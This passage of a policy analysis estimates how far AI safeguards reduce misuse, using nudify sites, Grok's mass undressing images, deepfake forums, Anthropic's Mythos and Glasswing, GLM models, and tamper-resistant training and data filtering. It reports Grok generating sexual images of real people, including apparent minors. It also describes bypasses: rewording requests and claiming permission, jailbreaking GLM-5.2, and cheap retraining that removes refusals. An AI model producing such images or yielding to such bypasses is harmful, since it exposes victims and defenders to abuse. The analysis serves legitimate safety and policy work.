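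Most misusers don't need even that much skill, because "nudify" websites will turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) lists 181 of these sites, which together averaged more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. Most give away a few images and then charge 10 to 50 cents per image.

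Hughes and colleagues suggest that these prices could measure how well safeguards on mainstream models work, since effective safeguards should make the service scarcer. On one forum in 2023, a seller charged \$1 per picture, or \$75 for 90. If that was typical, prices have fallen since. Cheaper computing would also lower prices, and one advertisement is weak evidence, but the prices don't suggest that refusals by the big companies have made such images hard to get.

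Switching is so easy that a casual user is held back mainly by not knowing the sites or not caring enough to look for them. Just over half of the visits to the ten biggest sites came from people who went there directly, which suggests that many were returning users. A quarter came through search engines.

### Grok before and after the limits

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs that other users had posted. Grok replied in public with the altered pictures. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images from Grok an hour over one day in early January. The other leading websites for such images together averaged 79 an hour, according to TechSpot. Some of the victims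 were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

X limited the feature to paying users on January 9 and added safeguards against undressing on January 14. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that in a sample of 20,000 images Grok posted on X in the last week of December, about half showed people in minimal clothing, mostly women. By January 13 and 14, the share was below 10 percent, so much of the drop came before the January 14 safeguards could have had their full effect. The paywall probably also reduced the total number of images, which the share doesn't measure.

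The limits covered only one way of reaching Grok, so anyone who knew about its website could switch to that instead of to another model. Grok's website and app went on producing far more explicit images than it had posted on X, and on January 19 AI Forensics was still finding pictures of people who appeared to be minors. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on the platform.

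Demand on X fell more slowly than supply. ISD collected over 428,000 posts between November 2025 and April 1, 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance, most of them from late December to January 11. Grok appears to have stopped complying, yet people posted more than 33,000 such requests in February and more than 15,000 in March. The people who kept asking presumably hadn't found, or hadn't bothered to find, another tool for that picture. Those who stopped may have lost interest as the news coverage faded or gone to a nudify site. ISD's counts can't be used to separate these two groups.

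Even if every misuser had moved from Grok to the nudify sites, the change would have been hard to see in the sites' traffic. Grok was producing 6,700 images an hour, or about 160,000 a day. The ten biggest nudify sites together received 161 million visits from December to February, or about 1.8 million a day. If all of Grok's images had moved to those sites, at one visit per image, their traffic would have grown by 9 percent. If a fifth had moved, it would have grown by less than 2 percent, and the sites' traffic varies by more than that for other reasons.

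The size of the outburst is a better clue. The nudify sites were already open, and most of the people who used Grok this way could have gone to one in November. Oh's comparison exaggerates the difference, because it counts images posted in public but not those that people made privately and kept. Still, a surge that large, within days of the idea spreading on X, suggests that many users were joining in something easy and visible rather than looking for a tool. People like that are unlikely to search for another one when the first stops working. However, some of them will have learned from the scandal that such tools exist, which makes them more likely to switch.

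For casual users the severity ratio probably fell too. Grok posted the altered picture under the victim's photograph, where she and her followers would see it. ISD found that many people who request such images want to humiliate the woman in public, and an image from a nudify site does that only if the user then posts it. A user determined to post it loses little by switching.

### When a site or a model library closes

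Habitual users are more likely to switch. In February 2018, Reddit banned a forum with over 90,000 subscribers where people swapped celebrities' faces into pornography. Many members moved to a new site, MrDeepfakes, which had more than 650,000 users when it shut down in May 2025, after a company it depended on withdrew its service. A week before the shutdown, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them on request.

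Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, measured what happened next on three other forums. They needed to know how much activity to expect had neither event occurred, so they built a comparison from the other pornographic sections of each forum. If $Y_t$ is the number of posts in the deepfake section in week $t$, and $X_{jt}$ the number in another section $j$, the effect is

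$$\text{gap}_t = Y_t - \sum_j w_j X_{jt}$$

The researchers chose nonnegative weights $w_j$ that add up to 1 so that the weighted sum tracked $Y_t$ as closely as possible before the event. To check whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the exercise for every other section, as if the event had targeted it, and ranked the results.

| Forum and section | Measure | Average gap per week | Rank of the change |
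|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

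In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on 4chan, an anonymous message board, 86 percent asked someone to make a sexual image of a real person, usually a private individual such as a classmate or colleague. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the closure and the new law moved the activity without reducing it.

The study rules out a large fall on these forums, but it can't give a value for $d$, because the rise is too big to consist of people who had left MrDeepfakes. Only 1,880 people ever contributed an image or video to that site in seven years, while Website A alone gained 111 newly active contributors a week for 23 weeks, more than 2,500 in total. Some of these were returning members, since the count includes anyone who posted again after two months of posting nothing, but most of the growth must have come from elsewhere. Activity on Website A also began to rise in March, before either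 event. The law had only just passed, its duty to remove images did not take effect until May 2026, and the researchers saw no sign that the forums were taking anything down.

Closing a library of models had a similar result. In spring 2025 Civitai, a website for sharing image models, banned add-ons that depict real people. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that users had saved copies and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's rules also prohibit sexual material of this kind, but *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) notes that enforcement depends on reports and on moderators keeping up. The 5,000 copies are about a seventh of the 35,000 add-ons that researchers had counted, but $d$ can't be estimated from that fraction. One surviving copy can serve everyone who wants it, and a few people can keep copies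 in circulation. 10a Labs found 8,164 compressed copies of uncensored text models, and three accounts had made 52 percent of them.

Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reports that a lawsuit by San Francisco's city attorney led to two settlements and shut down 11 nudify sites in California. Ten of the leading sites still received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, up 4 percent in six months, and one well-known site had more than doubled its traffic. Visitors moving from closed sites to open ones would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary competition between sites. A European Union ban on nudify tools, which took effect in the first week of December 2026, could provide a much better test of switching if somebody records traffic from EU and non-EU countries before and after that date.

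Nobody has done a comparable study of child sexual abuse images. Hughes and colleagues cite research which found that groups of offenders already retrain open models, partly to avoid the restrictions on the originals. A second group made such images with Grok, a mainstream product, when it allowed this. Evaluators should treat the two groups separately, because a safeguard can prevent much of the second group's misuse but very little of the first's.

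### Estimates for each group

The ranges below are the starting ranges, revised based on this evidence. They are still judgments, and they apply to safeguards on a strong closed model or service in December 2026.

| Group | Range for $d$ | How sure one can be | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner in cybercrime | 0.3–0.7 | Not very: many drop AI, but nobody knows how many drop the crime | Forum complaints, ready-made scripts |
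| Regular cybercriminal | 0.8–0.95 | Fairly sure that most switch, unsure of the exact share | Preference for open models, trade in resold and stolen access |
| State-backed group | 0.9–1 | Fairly sure, by reasoning from their means more than from observation | No data on what they do after a ban |
| Casual maker of sexual images | 0.05–0.3 | Moderately sure that it is low | Grok before and after January 2026 |
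| Habitual maker of sexual images | 0.7–0.95 | Fairly sure that it is high | MrDeepfakes, Civitai, nudify sites |
| Committed maker of child abuse images | 0.8–1 | Moderately sure | Groups that already adapt open models |

The range for beginners in cybercrime covers the ranges for both opportunists and novices with a lasting aim, because the two groups can't be separated in the forum study and because old scripts count as a substitute. For habitual makers of sexual images, the lower end of the range rises from 0.6 to 0.7. For casual makers, the substitutes are cheap and easy, but the range stays close to the estimate for impulsive users because the Grok episode suggests that most casual makers weren't looking for a tool.

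The mix of users affects the result as much as these ranges do. If casual users make 85 percent of the requests that an image safeguard blocks and habitual users make the rest, the overall $d$ is between 0.15 and 0.40. If each group makes half the requests, it is between 0.38 and 0.63. A provider can't see where blocked users go, but it can narrow the estimate with little effort by using each account's history before the block to count one-off and repeat requests.

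## Value the delay a safeguard buys

When a model refuses them, professional criminals will mostly switch to an unguarded one that works as well, but only once someone has released it. In April 2026, a few closed models could build attacks that no open-weight model could. Anthropic, which made one of the closed models, expected open-weight models to catch up. Until they did, restrictions on the closed models could still prevent harm, and defenders could use the time to fix weaknesses that attackers would later target.

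### Putting a number on the months

Let $b$ be the net harm a safeguard avoids in one month, which is the earlier $Nh(1 - ds)$ with $N$ counted by the month. Let $L$ be the number of months before misusers can get an unguarded model that does the job equally well. Let $G$ be the lasting gain from defenses that people build during those months and would not have built otherwise. The value of the delay is

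$$V = bL + G$$

Suppose attackers with unrestricted use of a new closed model would do an extra \$10 million of damage a month. The developer's safeguards prevent \$6 million of it, after allowing for attackers who use weaker tools instead. Five months later, an equally capable model without safeguards comes out, after which the developer's safeguards prevent nothing. The delay therefore avoids 5 × \$6 million, or \$30 million, of damage. Now suppose defenders outside the company use the five months to repair flaws, which cuts the later damage from \$10 million a month to \$8 million for two years. Their work avoids another 24 × \$2 million, or \$48 million, which is more than half of the total value $V$ of \$78 million.

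The \$30 million is also the shakier part, because $b$ shrinks during the five months instead of staying constant until the end. Open-weight models improve in steps, so blocked attackers have better substitutes as the months pass. If $b$ fell steadily from \$6 million to zero over the five months, the harm avoided would be \$15 million.

The safeguard may also only delay some of that harm. If a fraudster can't write convincing emails this month, this month's fraud is prevented for good. But an attacker who can't find a hidden flaw in a common program this month will find it in five months, when the open model arrives, unless someone has repaired it by then. Delaying that attacker is worth close to nothing unless defenders fix the flaw, and then the benefit belongs in $G$. Hacking with the strongest models is largely like this second example, so an evaluator has to check whether flaws were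 repaired during the delay before crediting a safeguard with much.

Any burden a safeguard puts on defenders reduces $G$. If it turns away people who repair software, it can shrink the gain it was meant to make possible.

### Mythos Preview goes to defenders first

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not put it on sale. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits and succeeded twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model built 181 working exploits.

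Only members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only program, could use the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia among the partners, along with more than 40 other organizations. Anthropic paid for \$100 million worth of use and gave \$4 million to groups that maintain open-source software, on which most commercial products depend. The partners were to find and repair flaws in their own code before this model or a similar one became widely available. In the terms above, Anthropic was trying to raise $G$ while $L$ lasted.

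Anthropic reported in May that after a month, most of the partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws, and together they had found more than 10,000. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the repair. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 repairs, about 6 percent, according to the company's public record, which Coopersmith (2026) quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier found the low number of repairs strange and objected that Anthropic was withholding details outsiders need to check its claims. He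 also disputed that the Mythos model was better than others at finding flaws.

Six weeks is not long for volunteers who maintain software in their spare time, so the May figure could have reflected how little time they'd had. But Anthropic had made about 16 reports for every repair that it knew of, so the maintainers still had a large backlog.

The ledger probably understates the gain. It leaves out code that the partners own and can fix without telling anyone, and Cloudflare's 400 serious bugs may well be fixed. Some maintainers may also have fixed flaws without Anthropic noticing. But in the open-source projects, where attackers can read the code as easily as defenders can, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still unfixed in late May, three months before a model without safeguards caught up.

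### The order of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released two further models. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 was the same model without those safeguards, and only vetted organizations could use it.

Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, presumably because it had no quick way to sort customers by nationality. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the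 directive.

The letter did not explain the security concern, which Anthropic understood to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that hardly anyone could release a new model under this standard. According to Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, White House adviser David Sacks blamed the company, saying it had declined to fix the problem on the government's terms.

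On June 26 the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It dropped the order altogether on June 30, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a license to export Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5 (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls.

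The order lasted 18 days, so $L$ is about 0.6 months. $b$ would be large only if misusers had been getting serious hacking help from Fable 5 despite its safeguards. Anthropic said testers had spent thousands of hours on those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The company has an interest in saying so, but the government published nothing to contradict it. The vetted defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks. On the public evidence, the order probably reduced $G$ and added very little to $bL$.

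### GLM-5.2 arrives during the shutdown

Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to its paying subscribers on June 13 and published the weights on June 16 (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Anyone could then download a capable hacking model while Americans could not log in to Fable 5, and many commentators took this as proof that the order was futile.

Sivesind's further claim, that GLM-5.2 matches Mythos at finding bugs, rests on a test that didn't include Mythos. The security company Semgrep measured how well models find one common type of flaw in web software. GLM-5.2 scored about 39 percent, and Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding tool, scored 32 to 37 percent. CAISI and AISI, who measured hacking ability more broadly, placed GLM-5.2 about level with the best closed models of February. A foreign attacker who lost Mythos-level help on June 12, if there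 was one, could not get it back from GLM-5.2 on June 16.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that within days of the model's release, members of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak it. Some did so by telling the model that they wanted to protect their own company, and others got it to explain how to bypass its own limits. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, who had followed the forums, added that much of the AI-made malware researchers were finding in real use was poor, and that criminals' skill had not caught up with their ambitions. If he is right, the effective lag extends past a model's release, because attackers also need time to learn to use it.

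### GLM-5.3 and the end of the lead

On August 14, Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, which it had deliberately trained to find security flaws. It let a few security partners use the model for two weeks before publishing the weights. According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said this was to their knowledge the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for holding back weights. Z.ai also said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training stays with the weights after release. Axios reported that Z.ai conceded it could not control what people did with the model after that point.

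By the company's own scores, GLM-5.3 found flaws about as well as Mythos 5, with 84.5 percent against 83.8 for Mythos 5. It was much weaker at turning them into working attacks, scoring 54.4 percent against 78.0, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. In a six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with April's Mythos Preview instead. Fasano and colleagues concluded on September 29 that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks on its own, and that its lax safeguards significantly increased what malicious hackers could do. In that comparison, GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 56 (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). By late August, an open-weight model had roughly caught up with the best closed model of April, but the closed models had improved by then.

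So the lead lasted 143 days, from April 7 to about August 28. In May, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had estimated that defenders had six to twelve months before comparable ability became widely available, but they had only three or four. The 143 days include Z.ai's own two-week hold, which probably led to few repairs, since open-source maintainers had fixed only 6 percent of Anthropic's reports after six weeks. The hold may have been useful mainly as a precedent.

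### What \$1,000 buys in October

When developers fix a security flaw in a program like Firefox, they usually publish the corrected code some time before users receive the update. During that interval, called the patch gap, anyone who can read the correction can work out the flaw and attack people who don't yet have the update. This used to take an expert a lot of time, but by June Mythos Preview could do a good part of the job. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reported that month that the model had built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes.

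In September and October, Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI tried the same kind of attack with GLM-5.3. To imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited money, they gave the model only what was public on the day each Firefox version came out. For all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, GLM-5.3 produced a web page that could steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it, even if they didn't click on anything. Each attack cost about \$1,000 in computing and took less than 48 hours, with the fastest taking 12.

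No company's safeguards, including Z.ai's, hindered the work, although the researchers say they behaved just like a real attacker except that they called the task a security exercise.

The \$1,000 does not include preparation. The project spent more than \$100,000 on Firefox in all, including the cost of building a realistic test environment, and a criminal starting from nothing would have to pay for some of that. He would also have to get people to visit his page. But he would pay for the preparation only once and could reuse it on every later version, much as a user who has set up an unguarded model can use it for any number of attempts.

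The same approach failed against Google's Chrome after about \$100,000 more in spending. Ament and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed, and they mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out five days after they published. Still, the difference between the two browsers means that $L$ has no single value, even for one model and one kind of crime. Attackers who wanted to use the patch gap in Firefox could do so by September, while those who wanted to use it in Chrome were still waiting at the end of October.

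Firefox had also been one of the better-examined programs in the world. Sivesind reports that Glasswing had already found 271 flaws in an early build. Even so, the attacks on the latest versions depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which GLM-5.3 found. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, repaired that flaw on October 27 after Epoch's researchers reported it. The head start had removed some flaws but had not made Firefox safe. Users also remained exposed until each repair reached them, which makes the speed of delivery a policy question of its own.

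### Is the debate moot?

Tom Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, wrote on June 26 that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". He argued that governments should plan for a world where everybody has a model at the level of Mythos 5 on their desk, and focus on securing their own systems and those of private companies.

Uren's main example is a young man in Addis Ababa who hacked at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Researchers got a copy of his files because he edited his résumé on a computer he was using for the attacks. His instructions were vague, and the models did most of the technical work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged him once and Opus 4.5 nine times, and each time he got through by rewording the request and saying he had permission. Uren thinks the man could now do the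 same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local machine.

That account is convincing for ordinary break-ins. The closed models' safeguards hardly ever stopped him, so $N$ was tiny, and a substitute of nearly equal quality was free, so there was no delay to value. But Anthropic was holding back the ability to build new attacks on well-maintained software, not help with ordinary break-ins, and when Uren wrote, no open-weight model had that ability at the level of Mythos Preview. Uren acknowledges that open models could not yet run fully automated campaigns. His prediction was early, but it came true two months later, at least for Firefox.

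The second half of the same column, on police operations against the networks that criminals use to spread malware, weakens the case for the word "unwinnable". One network that police shut down in May 2024 was back by October, and two others returned within three and six months. Uren still considers the operations worthwhile, because criminals lose time rebuilding and trust each other less, and he compares the work to mowing a lawn. A restriction on a closed model that holds for five months is no less useful than a police operation that holds for as long. He might answer, correctly, that police can raid the same network again but nobody can take back GLM-5.3. However, each new closed model starts a new lag.

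An earlier Lawfare column, from May, made a more modest case against holding back Mythos. It predicted that limiting the strongest models for 90 days to a group approved by the White House would achieve less than people hoped, and argued that the government should collect evidence first. It proposed tracking how many unknown flaws each new model finds, how severe they are, whether vendors fix them, and how well older and open-weight models perform at the same task. An evaluator would need these figures to estimate $G$, but hardly any are public apart from those in Anthropic's ledger.

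Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, however, calls the restrictions excessive and likely to be counterproductive for security in the long run. The June order fits that description better than Glasswing does, because the order took the model away from defenders. Safeguards aimed at attackers can also keep defenders from using a model. When Hugging Face wanted to investigate a break-in that summer, the US models refused to help, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead.

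### Would an open Mythos have been fine?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubted the alarm from the start. In the spring, the newsletter's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* granted that the danger to computer systems was more tangible than earlier worries about open models, such as help with biological weapons. On October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have led to more break-ins and sped up existing trouble, but not caused a new kind of disaster. He argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold and little had changed. Nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model.

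Lambert's opponents had made stronger claims, and *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects some of them. Anthropic had warned in April that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model.

The argument wrongly judges April by what happened in September. By then defenders had had nearly five months of notice, the large software companies had checked their own code with Mythos, and the industry knew what was coming. One would expect a quiet September whether the delay had worked or had never been necessary, and neither Lambert's evidence nor Anthropic's shows which is true.

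The repair figures slightly favor Lambert. If the open-source projects kept fixing flaws as slowly as they had up to late May, repairs there can't explain why so little happened. The large companies' own products may be different, but nobody outside those companies knows. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI put on general sale in April, also supports his view. According to Epoch AI, skeptics noted that it was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. But GPT-5.5 had safeguards and an owner who could close accounts, and a leaked Mythos would have had neither.

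A run of serious flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert's examples include PHP2Shell, which affected the programming language PHP, and disclosures about GitLab, a platform where software teams keep their code. The Wall Street Journal reported strain on the specialists who respond to break-ins. Lambert sees this as the system working, because more people and resources were going into repairs. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, then paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions. Lambert doubts that thefts from crypto companies are good evidence of new harm, since they have a long history.

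Lambert wrote his second post on October 30, in the middle of this. He largely stands by the first one but is nervous about it, and he concedes that "fine" understates what is coming for anyone who wasn't already expecting a rough period. He now expects the industry to go through an expensive change in how it works with software. He also gives more credit to the safety researchers who had described a new era of instability without predicting collapse. He restates his own view as closer to the idea that open models help keep attack and defense in balance. He also points out that an exploit is one of several steps in an attack. Epoch's attack on Firefox, for example, harms nobody until someone sets up the page and draws victims to it.

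The evidence from October supports both sides. By Lambert's account, people were finding critical flaws in popular software and building fixes, and the disruption had so far been limited to companies that run large digital products. That is roughly how a head start should work. But defenders had by then had Mythos Preview for six months, and critical flaws were still turning up in code as widely used as PHP. GLM-5.3 had been public for about eight weeks, so anyone who had used it to search PHP for flaws might have found some of them too, and perhaps somebody did and kept quiet. It is also possible that few criminals were looking, which is Baker's point about skill again, but an evaluator shouldn't count on that lasting.

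### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner made the case for valuing lead time in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, published in April 2025, a year before Mythos. She argues that each new best model takes more money and computing power to train than the last, but the cost of matching any given level then falls quickly, and within a couple of years a model at that level may run on a good home computer. A government can keep up with the best models by watching a few very large computing centers. But if it wants to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a beginner attack a power grid, away from everyone, it has to watch more and more people as the cost falls, and will eventually fail.

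Toner agrees with Uren that permanent restriction can't work, but she doesn't think restriction is pointless. She calls the gap between the best models and the widely available ones an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had similarly argued that limits on AI systems need to be complemented by societal adaptation. Toner names two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers and governments can delay an ability's spread with modest measures, such as keeping the newest models closed for a while, or they can foresee the spread earlier by testing models for dangerous abilities as they emerge.

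Glasswing is close to a trial of her first method. She warned that the buffer might be too short or the repairs too hard, and both happened to some degree. Five months was enough for the partners to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, but probably far too little for open-source maintainers to fix their share, judging by how few repairs they had made by late May. In the formula, $G$ depends on how many repairs reach users before $L$ runs out, so discoveries that arrive faster than anyone can handle them add almost nothing to $G$.

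The same five months can therefore be worth very different amounts for different harms. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that society can watch criminal hacking with open models happen and respond to it, at a cost of some billions of dollars in damage. If so, society could recover from losing the lead early. But a single release of an engineered disease could kill a great many people before anyone could learn from it. The defenses Toner lists against that also take longer to put in place: screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. A company can write a software fix in days, but a new vaccine takes years, and a lag of a few months would barely cover the planning. For biology, most of the usable time would have to come from her second method, and she thought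 that period had already begun in 2025, when OpenAI reported that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

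## Build safeguards into open-weight models

When Endo made Opana ER harder to crush in 2012, the pill stopped being an easy substitute for OxyContin. Nobody could do the same to heroin, because no legitimate company made it. A known company builds each open-weight model and can change it before publishing the weights, but afterwards it has no more control over the copies than Purdue had over heroin. Any safeguard in the model then has to keep working when the person it is meant to stop runs the model on their own computer.

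A safeguard that did this would also help closed models, because users they block fall back on open-weight ones. Making an open-weight model worse at a dangerous task lowers $r$, and with it $s$, for every closed model whose users might switch to it. Safeguards that are harder to remove also make the open-weight model harder to set up for misuse, which lowers $d$. Developers have three main methods: training the model to resist tampering, leaving dangerous material out of its training data, and releasing it in stages.

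### Training a model to resist tampering

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, and a small amount of further training can undo the refusals. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards survive further training, either by keeping the refusals in place or by making the knowledge hard to recover.

Several 2024 papers reported progress. In TAR, the developer simulates an attacker who retrains the model, and keeps adjusting the model until the simulated attack fails. In another method, circuit breaking, the developer scrambles the model's internal activity on dangerous topics and leaves its activity on other topics alone.

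Outside testers soon undid most of this. They usually measure resistance in steps, each a single update of the model's parameters on a small batch of examples. Inventors of defenses often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* puts the best result at only several hundred steps when other researchers attack the models. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* gives a lower figure, dozens of examples and a matter of minutes. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* found that fewer than 100 examples could reverse methods meant to make a model forget. The figures use different units and cover different methods, but none describes a serious obstacle for someone who knows how to train a model.

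TAR did badly in these tests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left it out of its comparisons because two earlier groups had found that it held up poorly against further training and made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. Methods that do survive several rounds of retraining also tend to make the model lose a lot of general knowledge. One likely reason for the early optimism is that each team trained its model against a narrow set of attacks, and an attacker can choose one that the team didn't try.

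Some of these defenses can also be removed by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues continued training circuit-breaking models on ordinary text unrelated to biology, the protection quickly wore off. A business could remove the safeguard this way by adapting such a model to its own documents.

Tamper resistance protects against misuse by people who lack the skill to retrain a model, but only until one skilled person retrains it and shares the altered copy.

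### Leaving dangerous material out

An attacker can't extract information a model never learned, so they would have to train the model on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea on biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on the full text collection and others on a filtered version.

Their filter first searched every document for terms from a list that another language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on risky biology. About 92 percent of the collection passed without further checks. In one version, a small classifier read some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The strictest version removed every flagged document, 8.4 percent of the main collection, including many harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

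The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent on the original set, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also added a harder version in which the model could not compare the answers side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The researchers found no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

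Then they attacked the models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best defenses added after training had lasted. Further training on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either.

That is by far the best published result, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost about \$100 at \$3 an hour each. A larger model would cost more to attack, and the attacker also needs the right text, which may be harder to get than the computing. Still, 10,000 steps should not be counted on to stop a well-funded group.

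Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing each answer, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking largely stopped them from using the abstracts, but when the researchers combined further training with the abstracts, every defense they had tried failed. Teaching the models false facts about dangerous biology gave no clear benefit and sometimes raised their scores.

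O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the passage, the user could have found it without the model, so the model adds little. That is right for facts on a single page but less clear for a project that draws on hundreds of papers. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and a model that knows the field may have the same advantage. If so, filtering would still reduce the help a model with web access could give, but according to *Open Technical Problems*, nobody had tested this in large models.

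OpenAI tried a milder version on its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, filtering hazardous material out of the training data and using roughly half as much of several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After the researchers trained both models to stop refusing requests, the models did about equally well on biology tests.

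The two results are compatible. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything on the subject, while OpenAI left half of the biology data in place, and a model can still learn a fact that appears in half as many documents. Model size may also matter. gpt-oss-120b is far larger than the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and researchers don't yet know whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filtering.

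Filtering also seems to last best when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering. It works poorly against simple behavior, such as insulting people, and against narrow topics within a field. In biology, keeping out a small body of dangerous knowledge may therefore mean removing a much larger body of useful knowledge around it. The researchers' general tests would not measure how much less useful the model had become to a working virologist.

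### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Filtering is harder for hacking than for biology, because the skills needed to find and exploit a flaw are close to those needed to write and repair software. In October 2026 Moonshot AI reported the results of its attempt at such filtering.

Moonshot noticed that its models got better at exploiting security flaws as it trained them more, although it had not set out to teach them this. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in a later stage of training. For the open-weight release, it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

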